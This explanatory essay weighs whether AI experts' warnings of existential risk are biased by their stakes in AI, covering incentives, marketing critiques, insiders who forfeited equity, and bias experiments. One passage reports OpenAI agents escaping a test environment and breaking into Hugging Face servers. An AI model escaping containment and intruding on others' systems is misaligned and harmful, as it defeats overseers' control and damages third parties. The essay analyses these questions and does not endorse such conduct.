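# Are AI experts' views on AI risk biased by their stake in AI?

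## The argument and where it comes from

Some of the experts who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Critics argue that outsiders should discount these warnings because the experts have a stake in AI. They could gain or lose money, career prospects or reputation depending on what investors, governments and the public come to believe about it. The argument is much like the American saying "Don't ask the barber whether you need a haircut," which is about advice from people who earn money when you take it.

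Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI experts gain money, career prospects or reputation when other people believe that AI poses an existential risk.
2. People who gain from a belief tend to hold it, or profess it, more strongly than their evidence warrants.
3. AI experts therefore probably overstate the existential risk.
4. Outsiders mostly cannot check the evidence for themselves, so they cannot tell how large the overstatement is.
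5. Conclusion: outsiders should give the experts' warnings little weight.

Such an effect is usually called incentive bias, a shift in what someone believes or says that comes from their stake rather than from evidence. Whether AI experts gain from sounding the alarm depends on salaries, share prices and grants, and the answer could differ between groups of experts. Whether such gains change people's beliefs, and by how much, is a question for psychology. The conclusion refers to "little weight", but the premises don't determine how little, since they would be equally true if experts overstated the risk by a tenth or by a factor of a hundred. Some people also draw the stronger conclusion that AI is not dangerous, which does not follow from the premises.

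### The saying

Many people credit the saying to the investor Warren Buffett, but Barry Popik, in *Never ask a barber if he thinks you need a haircut*, traces it to 1909, twenty-one years before Buffett was born. On 10 February of that year the Lowell Sun, a Massachusetts newspaper, reported a talk by Charles Burleigh to a textile club. Burleigh granted that it was "poor judgment to ask a barber if you need a haircut", as if his audience already knew the line, but he went on to argue for trusting a seller's expertise. A man can judge his own hair, but if Burleigh were equipping a textile mill, he said, he would choose the electrical manufacturer with the broadest experience and rely on it, working through his own mill engineer.

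The earliest use that Popik found is therefore also an objection to the saying. Burleigh thought the rule was sound when the customer can check the answer in a mirror, but bad when the customer needs the seller's knowledge. AI risk is much more like the mill than the haircut. In 1913 an Ohio newspaper made a joke of the saying, warning men with heart trouble not to ask a barber whether they need a haircut, because he might say no. The joke works because everyone expects the barber to say yes, the only answer he gains from. It is less obvious which answer about AI risk would benefit an AI expert.

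Daniel Greenberg, a journalist who covered American science policy, made the saying a rule about experts. Hart, in *Return of the gadfly*, describes him as a forty-year irritant to the scientific establishment who looked for the self-interest behind its lofty rhetoric. Greenberg used the saying as the title of a Saturday Review article on 25 November 1972. He is usually said to have been writing about scientists' advice, a fair inference from his beat and from a science policy book that cited the article a year later. By 1977, in a Washington Post column on quackery, he was calling the saying the "First Law of Expert Advice", according to a 1980 book by the economist Gordon Tullock, quoted by Popik.

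Buffett later used the line in *Warren Buffett's 1982 Shareholder Letter*, against investment bankers who reassure a chief executive that an overpriced acquisition is sound. His wording matches Greenberg's title exactly. He may have picked the line up from Greenberg, since he sat on the board of the Washington Post at some point, but that is a guess. He used it again at his company's 1994 annual meeting, this time about the profit projections that sellers of businesses give to buyers, according to NDTV's *Old video of Warren Buffett giving essential advice to new investors resurfaces*. In *Warren Buffett's 2019 Shareholder Letter*, from February 2020, he called it "a venerable caution", which suggests that he didn't coin it.

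In the 2020 letter, Buffett also suggests a remedy, which is for a company considering a deal to hire two advisers, one to argue for it and one to argue against it, and pay the winner perhaps ten times what the loser gets. The board would still get expert advice, but from people with opposite financial stakes.

### Matthews's remark and Wiblin's replies

No particular critic of AI researchers is known for using the barber saying, but Dylan Matthews, a columnist at Vox, gave a clear early statement of the complaint behind it. In the summer of 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, at a Google campus in Mountain View, California. He came away worried that the movement, which had begun with global poverty, was giving more and more of its attention to research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.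 At the risk of overgeneralizing, he wrote in an article that also reached readers through NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the computer science majors had "convinced each other" that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes the remark and the wider charge that the movement's ideas reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". The interest at stake differs slightly from the barber's, which is a fee. Matthews's computer scientists stood to gain the flattering belief that the world most needed what they were already good at. Matthews was also complaining about who attended. If nearly everyone at a conference has the same training, they can persuade one another of a conclusion without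 any of them being paid to reach it.

Effective altruists took the article seriously. A joint reply, *Effective altruism is a big tent*, called it well worth reading. Robert Wiblin, a member of the movement, gave the most direct answer, disputing the facts.

Wiblin first replied that most of the early worriers were not computer scientists, who he wrote had been relatively resistant to the concern. They were more often mathematicians, philosophers or people who worked between disciplines, and he was studying genetics and economics when he first became concerned. He also denied that the belief was attractive. Early on, most people who held it felt helpless, because there was no clear path to a solution and most of them thought they were unqualified to look for one. Many became anxious and despondent, which would be an unusual response to a belief that made them feel like heroes. Almost everyone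 he knew who was now especially worried about AI had earlier expected to do good in other ways, such as reducing poverty or the suffering of farm animals, so they did not need AI to feel useful. Another point made at the time was that the money in computer science was in ordinary companies, so the convenient belief for a programmer was that one should take a well-paid job and give the salary away.

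These replies seriously weaken Matthews's remark as a historical claim, because if philosophers started the worry and computer scientists resisted it, it can't have come from computer scientists' vanity. But the replies are one insider's recollections, without counts, and the people Wiblin knew in 2015 were those who had stayed in the movement. Anyone who found the idea too bleak or too silly had probably left. People who despair about AI risk can also have a stake in it, because a frightening belief can give them standing among others who share it. And the replies describe a small movement in which hardly anyone could earn a living from AI risk. Today, AI safety researchers are employed to prevent harm from advanced AI, and their jobs depend on others taking the risk seriously.

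Wiblin also objected that someone who uses the argument can't learn from anyone's testimony, though this concerns the argument's logic rather than the facts. He acknowledged that other biases might exaggerate worry about AI. People in many periods have believed they were living at the decisive moment of history, and most were wrong. Someone with no stake in AI can make the same mistake, so showing that a person has nothing to gain would not rule it out.

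### The marketing version

The complaint has since moved from students to chief executives. In April 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after his company unveiled a model so powerful that it gave only a few partners access. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". Both men run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, and Altman was talking about a competitor. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his stake should therefore discount Altman's dismissal of it too. In *AI "might kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) extends the charge to warnings of extinction, arguing that they can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

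This version is narrower than Matthews's, because it covers a few executives with products to sell and hardly applies to a professor with none. It is also harsher, because it doesn't require self-deception. An executive can say something because it sells, without believing it. In a 2026 interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, the journalist Jasmine Sun said that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks the question is becoming a bias of its own. Her answer is to ask people with different interests, including academics, officials, both political parties and independent experts, and to take a claim more seriously when many of them agree.

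### Three claims that a stake could distort

An expert who talks up AI may be claiming that it is important, near or dangerous. Important means that AI will greatly change the economy, science or daily life. Near means that systems matching or exceeding human abilities will arrive soon. Dangerous means that there is a serious chance of AI causing a catastrophe. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Many investors, for example, think that AI is important and near but not especially dangerous.

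A 2015 review by the blogger Scott Alexander shows that a person could then worry about AI without thinking human-level AI was close, though far fewer people would call it distant now. Alexander collected public statements by prominent AI researchers (full professors with highly cited papers or respected scientists at large companies) who had said something strong about extreme risk or a near-term leap to superhuman AI. According to the summary in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), the sceptics repeatedly said that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. Alexander agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems. Alexander chose the researchers by reputation and by how strongly they had spoken,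 so the review is not evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

Much of the barber argument's appeal comes from conflating these claims. It is easy to show that AI experts gain when people think AI is important, because that belief brings customers, grants and students. But showing that they gain when people think AI is dangerous takes separate evidence, because that belief can also bring regulation, public hostility and doubts about whether the work should continue.

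### Three ways for expert opinion to mislead

If AI experts turn out to be more worried than other people, incentive bias is one explanation. Another is selection into the field, because people who already think AI matters tend to choose AI as a career. If the evidence comes from a survey, there may also be non-response bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't.

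An invented example shows how much the last two can affect a survey's results even when money plays no part. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science students already think AI could end in catastrophe. Half of the worried students go into AI, against one in ten of the others. The field gains 50 worried people and 90 unworried ones, so about 36% of them are worried, compared with 10% of the students, though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose all 140 are then sent a questionnaire, and 60% of the worried reply but only 20% of the unworried. The response rate, the share of those invited who answer, is about 34%. Of the 48 replies, 30 come from worried people, so a newspaper could accurately report that more than 60% of the AI experts surveyed fear a catastrophe.

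Incentive bias could have produced the same result. Suppose 140 students enter AI regardless of their opinions, so that only 14 of them are worried, and another 36 become worried because of their careers. The field is again 36% worried, and a single survey cannot distinguish this case from the previous one. The difference matters for correcting the figure. Surveying only retired researchers might remove part of the stake, but it would not correct for who went into AI in the first place. Following up with people who ignored the questionnaire would help with non-response but would not remove the stake.

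Selection can also make the field less worried than the students it drew on, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may refuse to help build it. And selection doesn't always cause error. Some people go into a subject because they have understood something about it that others have missed, and the 900 unworried students in the example may be wrong.

A survey such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts repeatedly sends to authors at leading AI conferences, can show what respondents say they believe, how widely they disagree, and whether their answers change between rounds. It cannot show why they hold those beliefs or whether they are right. Forecasts of existential risk are unusually hard to check because there is no record of past human extinctions to compare them with. Skill at building AI systems is also not obviously skill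 at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

### A biased speaker can still be right

A speaker's stake can make their testimony weaker evidence, but it does not change what is true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Someone who decides that a piece of testimony is worthless is left with whatever other evidence they had, and has no new reason to believe the opposite. Likewise, as Wiblin said, the failure of Matthews's argument was not evidence that AI really is a problem.

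Wiblin drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. He guessed that the first people to raise the alarm about them had been close to the relevant physics, since nobody else could have known. He was right. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, was the main force behind the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible, and suggested finding money to speed up the physicists' experiments.

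## What people in AI gain or lose by calling it dangerous

The barber argument's first premise, that AI experts gain from alarm about AI, may be true for people in some AI jobs but not others. The table shows what each group stands to gain or lose if the public believes AI is important, and if it believes AI is dangerous.

| Role | If the public believes AI is important | If the public believes AI is dangerous |
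|---|---|---|
| Company founder | Gains customers, investors and a higher share price | May gain a name for power or for care, and rules that burden rivals; may lose sales and the freedom to release models |
| Employee with shares | Gains as the shares rise, and attracts better job offers | Loses if regulation or public hostility lowers the share price; gains if danger impresses investors |
| Academic researcher | Gains grants, students and an audience | May gain safety grants; may face limits on research and blame for past work |
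| AI safety researcher | Gains a little, since few people fund safety work on a minor technology | Gains jobs, funding and influence, provided people think research can help |
| Researcher on AI's present harms | Gains an audience for work on fraud or deepfakes | Gains if "danger" means those harms; may lose attention if it means extinction |
| Founder who plays the risk down | Gains customers, investors and a higher share price | Loses sales and freedom to operate, and looks reckless |

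All six groups gain from the belief that AI is important. What they gain or lose from the belief that it is dangerous depends on what people think the danger is and who they think can prevent it.

### Founders and employees

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83, but trading opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the close it was worth $1.75 trillion. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes the pressure it now faces from shareholders to profit from a technology its own leaders call an existential threat.

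Investors pay such prices because they think AI is important. The belief that AI is dangerous helps Anthropic less directly, because the company presents itself as the careful one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". A customer who thinks AI is harmless has no reason to prefer a careful supplier, so the most convenient belief for Anthropic is probably that AI is dangerous in other companies' hands. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company of racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible AI lab, according to Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*.

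Founders can also lose a great deal when their AI is seen as dangerous. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

Employees with shares have the same kind of stake on a smaller scale. One hundred-thousandth of Anthropic was worth $17.5 million at the end of its first day of trading. In December 2015, a commenter on Wiblin's post *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015) could still say that the money was not in AI research. Altman, Elon Musk and others had announced OpenAI, then a nonprofit, four days earlier. In 2016 it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million, according to its tax filing. These figures come from two unusually successful companies and are not typical salaries,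 but they show that AI research can now make people rich. A programmer who wants to be rich therefore has a financial reason to believe that AI research is the best use of a programmer's time.

### Researchers and sceptical founders

Academics without shares still want grants, good students and an audience. Another commenter on *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves* wrote that researchers in any field can be expected to think their field is very important, and that from the outside "they sort of all sound the same". That is a sensible reason to discount a professor's claim that AI is important, but a weaker reason to discount a claim that it is dangerous, because persuading the public of the danger may bring restrictions on the whole field.

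AI safety researchers have the clearest stake in calling AI dangerous, and there are far more of them than there used to be. In 2017 Amodei said on a podcast that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic alone moved more than 100 technical employees onto projects such as alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

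Two things limit that stake. First, nobody hires researchers to work on a problem that can't be solved, so safety researchers benefit from people believing the danger is serious only if those people also believe research can reduce it. Second, many safety researchers could do other work in AI. The employees Anthropic moved had been making its models more capable, so the skills evidently overlap. If the public stopped worrying, a technical safety researcher would lose only the difference between their present job and their next best one, which might pay just as well. A campaigner at a nonprofit probably has fewer alternatives and so a larger stake.

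Researchers who study AI's present harms compete with safety researchers for some of the same attention. If the public can only worry about so much, those who study present harms have a stake in the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. If the barber argument applies to safety researchers, it also applies to researchers on present harms.

The founder who plays the risk down is the closest match to the barber. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. In September 2026, when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.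 LeCun and Huang both benefit most if the public thinks AI is important and harmless, which is what we would expect a purely self-interested seller to tell a customer.

### Three stories of self-interested alarm

Critics who think the warnings serve the companies tend to make one of three arguments. The most familiar is that calling the technology dangerous advertises its power. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, mentions the cynics' view that AI labs had reason to talk up their technology before selling shares to the public. This argument is more plausible when the audience is investors rather than customers. A business can try a model and see whether it does the work, but an investor is buying a share of profits that may be ten years away and has to rely more on what the company says about the future. But a company can also advertise its technology's power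 by publishing impressive results, which frighten people much less.

Another argument is that alarm about extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) lists fraud, violation of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says claims about existential threats may create a "convenient smokescreen", whether or not anyone intends it. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) raises the same suspicion about Amodei's September essay and calls its remedies "relatively toothless".

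Ball also thinks that alarm can shift blame. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he cites, pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A company gains if people blame such an event on a frightening technology rather than on its own security failures.

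The distraction story works only if public attention is limited, so that worry about extinction displaces worry about fraud. But frightened voters could instead become keener to regulate AI of every kind. Amodei's warnings encourage regulation, and by November he was asking for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models.

Ball thinks that Coxon was truly worried, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, was acting in good faith. He still argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Much of his case concerns the quality of their reasons. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could come about, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI break-in, an example that required no inside knowledge, and no one seemed curious about how Hubinger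 had reached his number. These are fair complaints, but they would apply equally to someone with no stake. Ball is just as scornful of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. That example fits the incentives better, because every founder gains from exaggerating how important AI is.

Companies could also gain from calling AI dangerous through regulation. If governments think AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they may let only a few well-connected companies build it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. People on the right and the left both worry about this. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.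 Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

This story makes the most economic sense of the three, since a large company can usually bear the cost of complying with rules more easily than a small one. How well it applies depends largely on which companies the rules would cover. The laws that Amodei proposed in November would apply to frontier AI companies, including his own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. A company that wanted a single friendly regulator would be unlikely to ask for this, because it could then face up to fifty state regulators as well. But such rules could still keep out a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, and proposing a law doesn't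 burden a company unless the law passes.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers all three stories clearly false. He is not neutral, because he wrote a widely read AI scenario with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. The three points in his reply vary in strength.

Alexander argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. His evidence includes ESPAI, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, and the warnings of Hinton and Bengio. He writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton. As Alexander mentions in the same paragraph, Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Bengio, a university professor, is a better example. The mistake doesn't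 ruin the argument, because resigning to criticize a product is a poor way to promote it. But Alexander's evidence shows that many outsiders are worried, not that they are as worried as insiders. Showing that would require asking both groups the same question.

Some outsiders have given up one stake in AI and taken on another. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. His work now depends on people thinking that alignment is a problem.

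The point about timing is stronger. Alexander shows that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the remark. Neither man can have invented the worry to sell his product, because it didn't exist yet. Timing also counts in LeCun's favour, because he was dismissing the danger long before he founded his present company, although he was then working for Meta.

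A founder with a sincere, long-held fear of AI may still talk about it more often when doing so impresses investors, or stress the parts that make the company look responsible. Statements from 2013 can't rule that out. Some evidence suggests that alarm did not look profitable at the time. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of how Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how it could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of an old dispute, but if fear was an obvious way to raise money, it is odd that Brockman didn't see it.

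Finally, he argues that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. The twenty days in June when Anthropic could not sell its best models suggest that he is right. But companies sometimes do stupid things, and his argument only counts against a deliberate plan. It doesn't rule out sincere beliefs that are biased by people's attachment to their work. Ball and Alexander agree that many of the people giving warnings believe them, so their disagreement is not really about whether the warnings are marketing.

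### What insiders have given up

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. Such statements are better evidence of sincerity than ordinary ones, and the clearest examples come from people who have left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. Alexander writes that this could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares from former employees who refused, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he decided. He then started the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, which gave him a new stake in AI being seen as dangerous, though probably a much less lucrative one.

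Coxon's financial interest is harder to judge. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep). Alexander says Coxon was likely giving up millions of dollars. Mills gives no figure, so this is a guess, but the stock market listing ten weeks later makes it a reasonable one. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He did still own shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he had also accused of "gambling with our lives". Those shares would fall if his warning frightened investors, in which case he spoke against his interest, but they would rise if danger really is good advertising. His OpenAI shares therefore can't be used to refute the advertising story without first assuming that it is false.

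Giving up his Anthropic shares doesn't have this problem, because he would have lost them whatever investors thought of the warning. It is good evidence that he meant the warning, but not that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors; he feared what competition would do later. He also gained a large audience, with more than 115 million views of his announcement within days.

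Other insiders made promises, such as Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of surviving. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected such posts, asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would follow through when the company sold its shares. The question is sarcastic but reasonable, because such an offer costs the person making it nothing until someone can accept it.

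Signatories of the open statement of July 2026 lost very little by signing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, a number that later rose to 1,386, wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, should that become necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so a junior employee at Anthropic or OpenAI could sign without defying the boss. Employees of Google and Meta signed too, which makes it unlikely that one company was using the statement to get ahead of another, but doesn't exclude an interest that all the large companies share. The statement is also not strong evidence against the view that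 such warnings are advertising, since readers learn from it that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it.

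Anthropic was giving up something measurable, which Legum had seen no sign of a frontier company doing in September. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. But if the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

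The AI Futures Project wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so it has some reason to find smaller measures inadequate. Häggström (2026) also finds them inadequate, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says Amodei's offer is like slowing down to 85.

How much Anthropic lost from the delay matters more for judging its sincerity than how long the delay postponed dangerous AI. A company could lose customers to a rival in six weeks even if the delay barely changed when dangerous AI arrived. But the company loses less if its research continues during the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied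 that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work.

Anthropic's share price showed no sign of a serious loss. It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It had also risen by more than 10% in the previous session, after falling below the offer price, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. The delay is therefore modest evidence of sincerity, stronger than the July statement because Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, but much weaker than a resignation that forfeits shares.

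### Pressures to stay quiet

Coxon reported that many AI executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If people in AI gained simply by sounding the alarm, one would expect the opposite. He named nobody, however, and outsiders can't check private conversations. Several current and former employees of AI companies publicly agreed that their colleagues really were afraid, although Zeteo picked its examples because they sounded the alarm. Altman's public record fits the pattern Coxon described. According to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, but did not mention that threat when he testified to Congress in 2023, where he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity.

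Employees have more direct reasons to be careful about what they say. The promise that Kokotajlo refused to sign would have made criticism expensive, and employees with unvested shares have a reason to avoid trouble until the shares vest. Employees may also fear losing their jobs. At the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

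OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

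Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has an interest in denying that it punishes candour, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. But the dismissals could discourage others in either case, because colleagues have to guess what could get them fired. In their letter, which Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) dates to 8 October, the three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". That is their own impression, and the pressure hasn't silenced everyone, since Hubinger and others had endorsed Coxon's warning a month earlier while still employed at frontier AI companies. Still, because of this pressure, employees who say nothing about the danger may be worried but keeping quiet, perhaps until their shares vest, or they may not be worried at all.

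## How a stake can change what an expert believes

An employee who keeps quiet until their shares vest has changed what they say but not what they think. The barber argument's second premise covers changes in what experts say and changes in what they think. There are four main ways experts with a stake in AI could come to sound different from everyone else.

The simplest mechanism is deliberate exaggeration, where experts privately think one thing and tell the public another. In motivated reasoning, experts go easier on evidence that suits them and come to sincerely believe what is convenient. With selection into the field, nobody changes their mind, because the people who take jobs in AI already held unusual views about it. Experts can also absorb their colleagues' views. Someone who has lunch every day with people expecting superintelligence within five years will probably find the idea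 less strange after a while. This was part of Matthews's complaint about the Google conference.

Strictly speaking, only exaggeration and motivated reasoning are incentive bias. Selection is not, because the belief comes first and leads to the stake. Nor is influence from colleagues, because it can affect an unpaid volunteer as easily as a shareholder.

A rival explanation is that insiders believe different things because they know more. An electrician who warns you about old wiring makes money from rewiring houses, but he has also seen more burnt sockets than you have. Suppose a survey found that people with ten years in AI were twice as worried about it as new recruits. The veterans might have more to gain from alarm, they might have talked each other into it, they might have learned something, or their calmer colleagues might have left. Researchers would have to follow people over time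 or compare what they say in different settings to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | When someone joins the field | In private | When they leave for work with no stake in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | Their public statements change, but their belief doesn't | They sound different from their public statements | Their public statements return to what they believe |
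| Motivated reasoning | Their belief moves towards what suits the job | They say the same as in public | Their belief may slowly drift back |
| Selection into the field | Nothing changes | They say the same as in public | Nothing changes |
| Absorbing colleagues' views | Their belief moves towards their colleagues', whether or not it suits the job | They say much the same as in public | Their belief drifts towards their new colleagues' |
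| Greater knowledge | Their belief moves as they learn | They say the same as in public | Nothing changes, since they keep what they learned |

These are tendencies, and people won't always fit them. Someone may stick to an old opinion out of pride, for example, or keep their shares after they leave.

### Roles assigned at random

It is hard to study whether a stake changes what working experts believe, because their beliefs may have influenced their choice of job. Lawyers tend to overrate their own side's chances, but Spamann (2020) notes in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that they also choose which side to work for. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

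*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment with 98 business students. Every student read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. In each pair, one student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they bargained over a settlement, both guessed the award made by a judge who had read the same papers. An accurate guess earned them money or marks, so they had a reason to be honest with themselves.

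On average, the motorcyclists still guessed $21,783 more than the drivers, a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560. Neither selection nor knowledge can explain the gap, because the experimenters assigned the roles at random and gave everyone the same information. The gap was also costly, since 35% of these pairs failed to settle and ran up legal fees. The experimenters asked a separate group of pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. In that group, only 4% failed to settle, and the gap fell to $4,676, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

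The bias seems to arise while people weigh the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes it to selective evaluation of information. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which each side remembered more of the arguments in its own favour and expected a judge to find those arguments stronger.

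If so, it should matter when people learn which side they are on. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the experiment that tested this. Some students learned their role before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Students who knew their role from the start settled less often. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in a computer laboratory. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller, and one of the statistical analyses favoured no effect at all, though Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success.

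If the order does matter, people such as Amodei, who was discussing the risk before he worked in technology, should be less biased about the arguments that existed then. But most of the evidence about today's models appeared after he began running a company.

Spamann's own experiment shows that even a briefly held role can bias predictions. He had 391 law students take part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of a real insider trading case, most of them within about 40 minutes of learning their role. Half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who argued for the defendant and 40% of those who played judges. Reminding some students that they should now answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference. Spamann also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is what one would see if 70% of the students had no bias. So even if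 AI experts are biased on average, many of them may not be.

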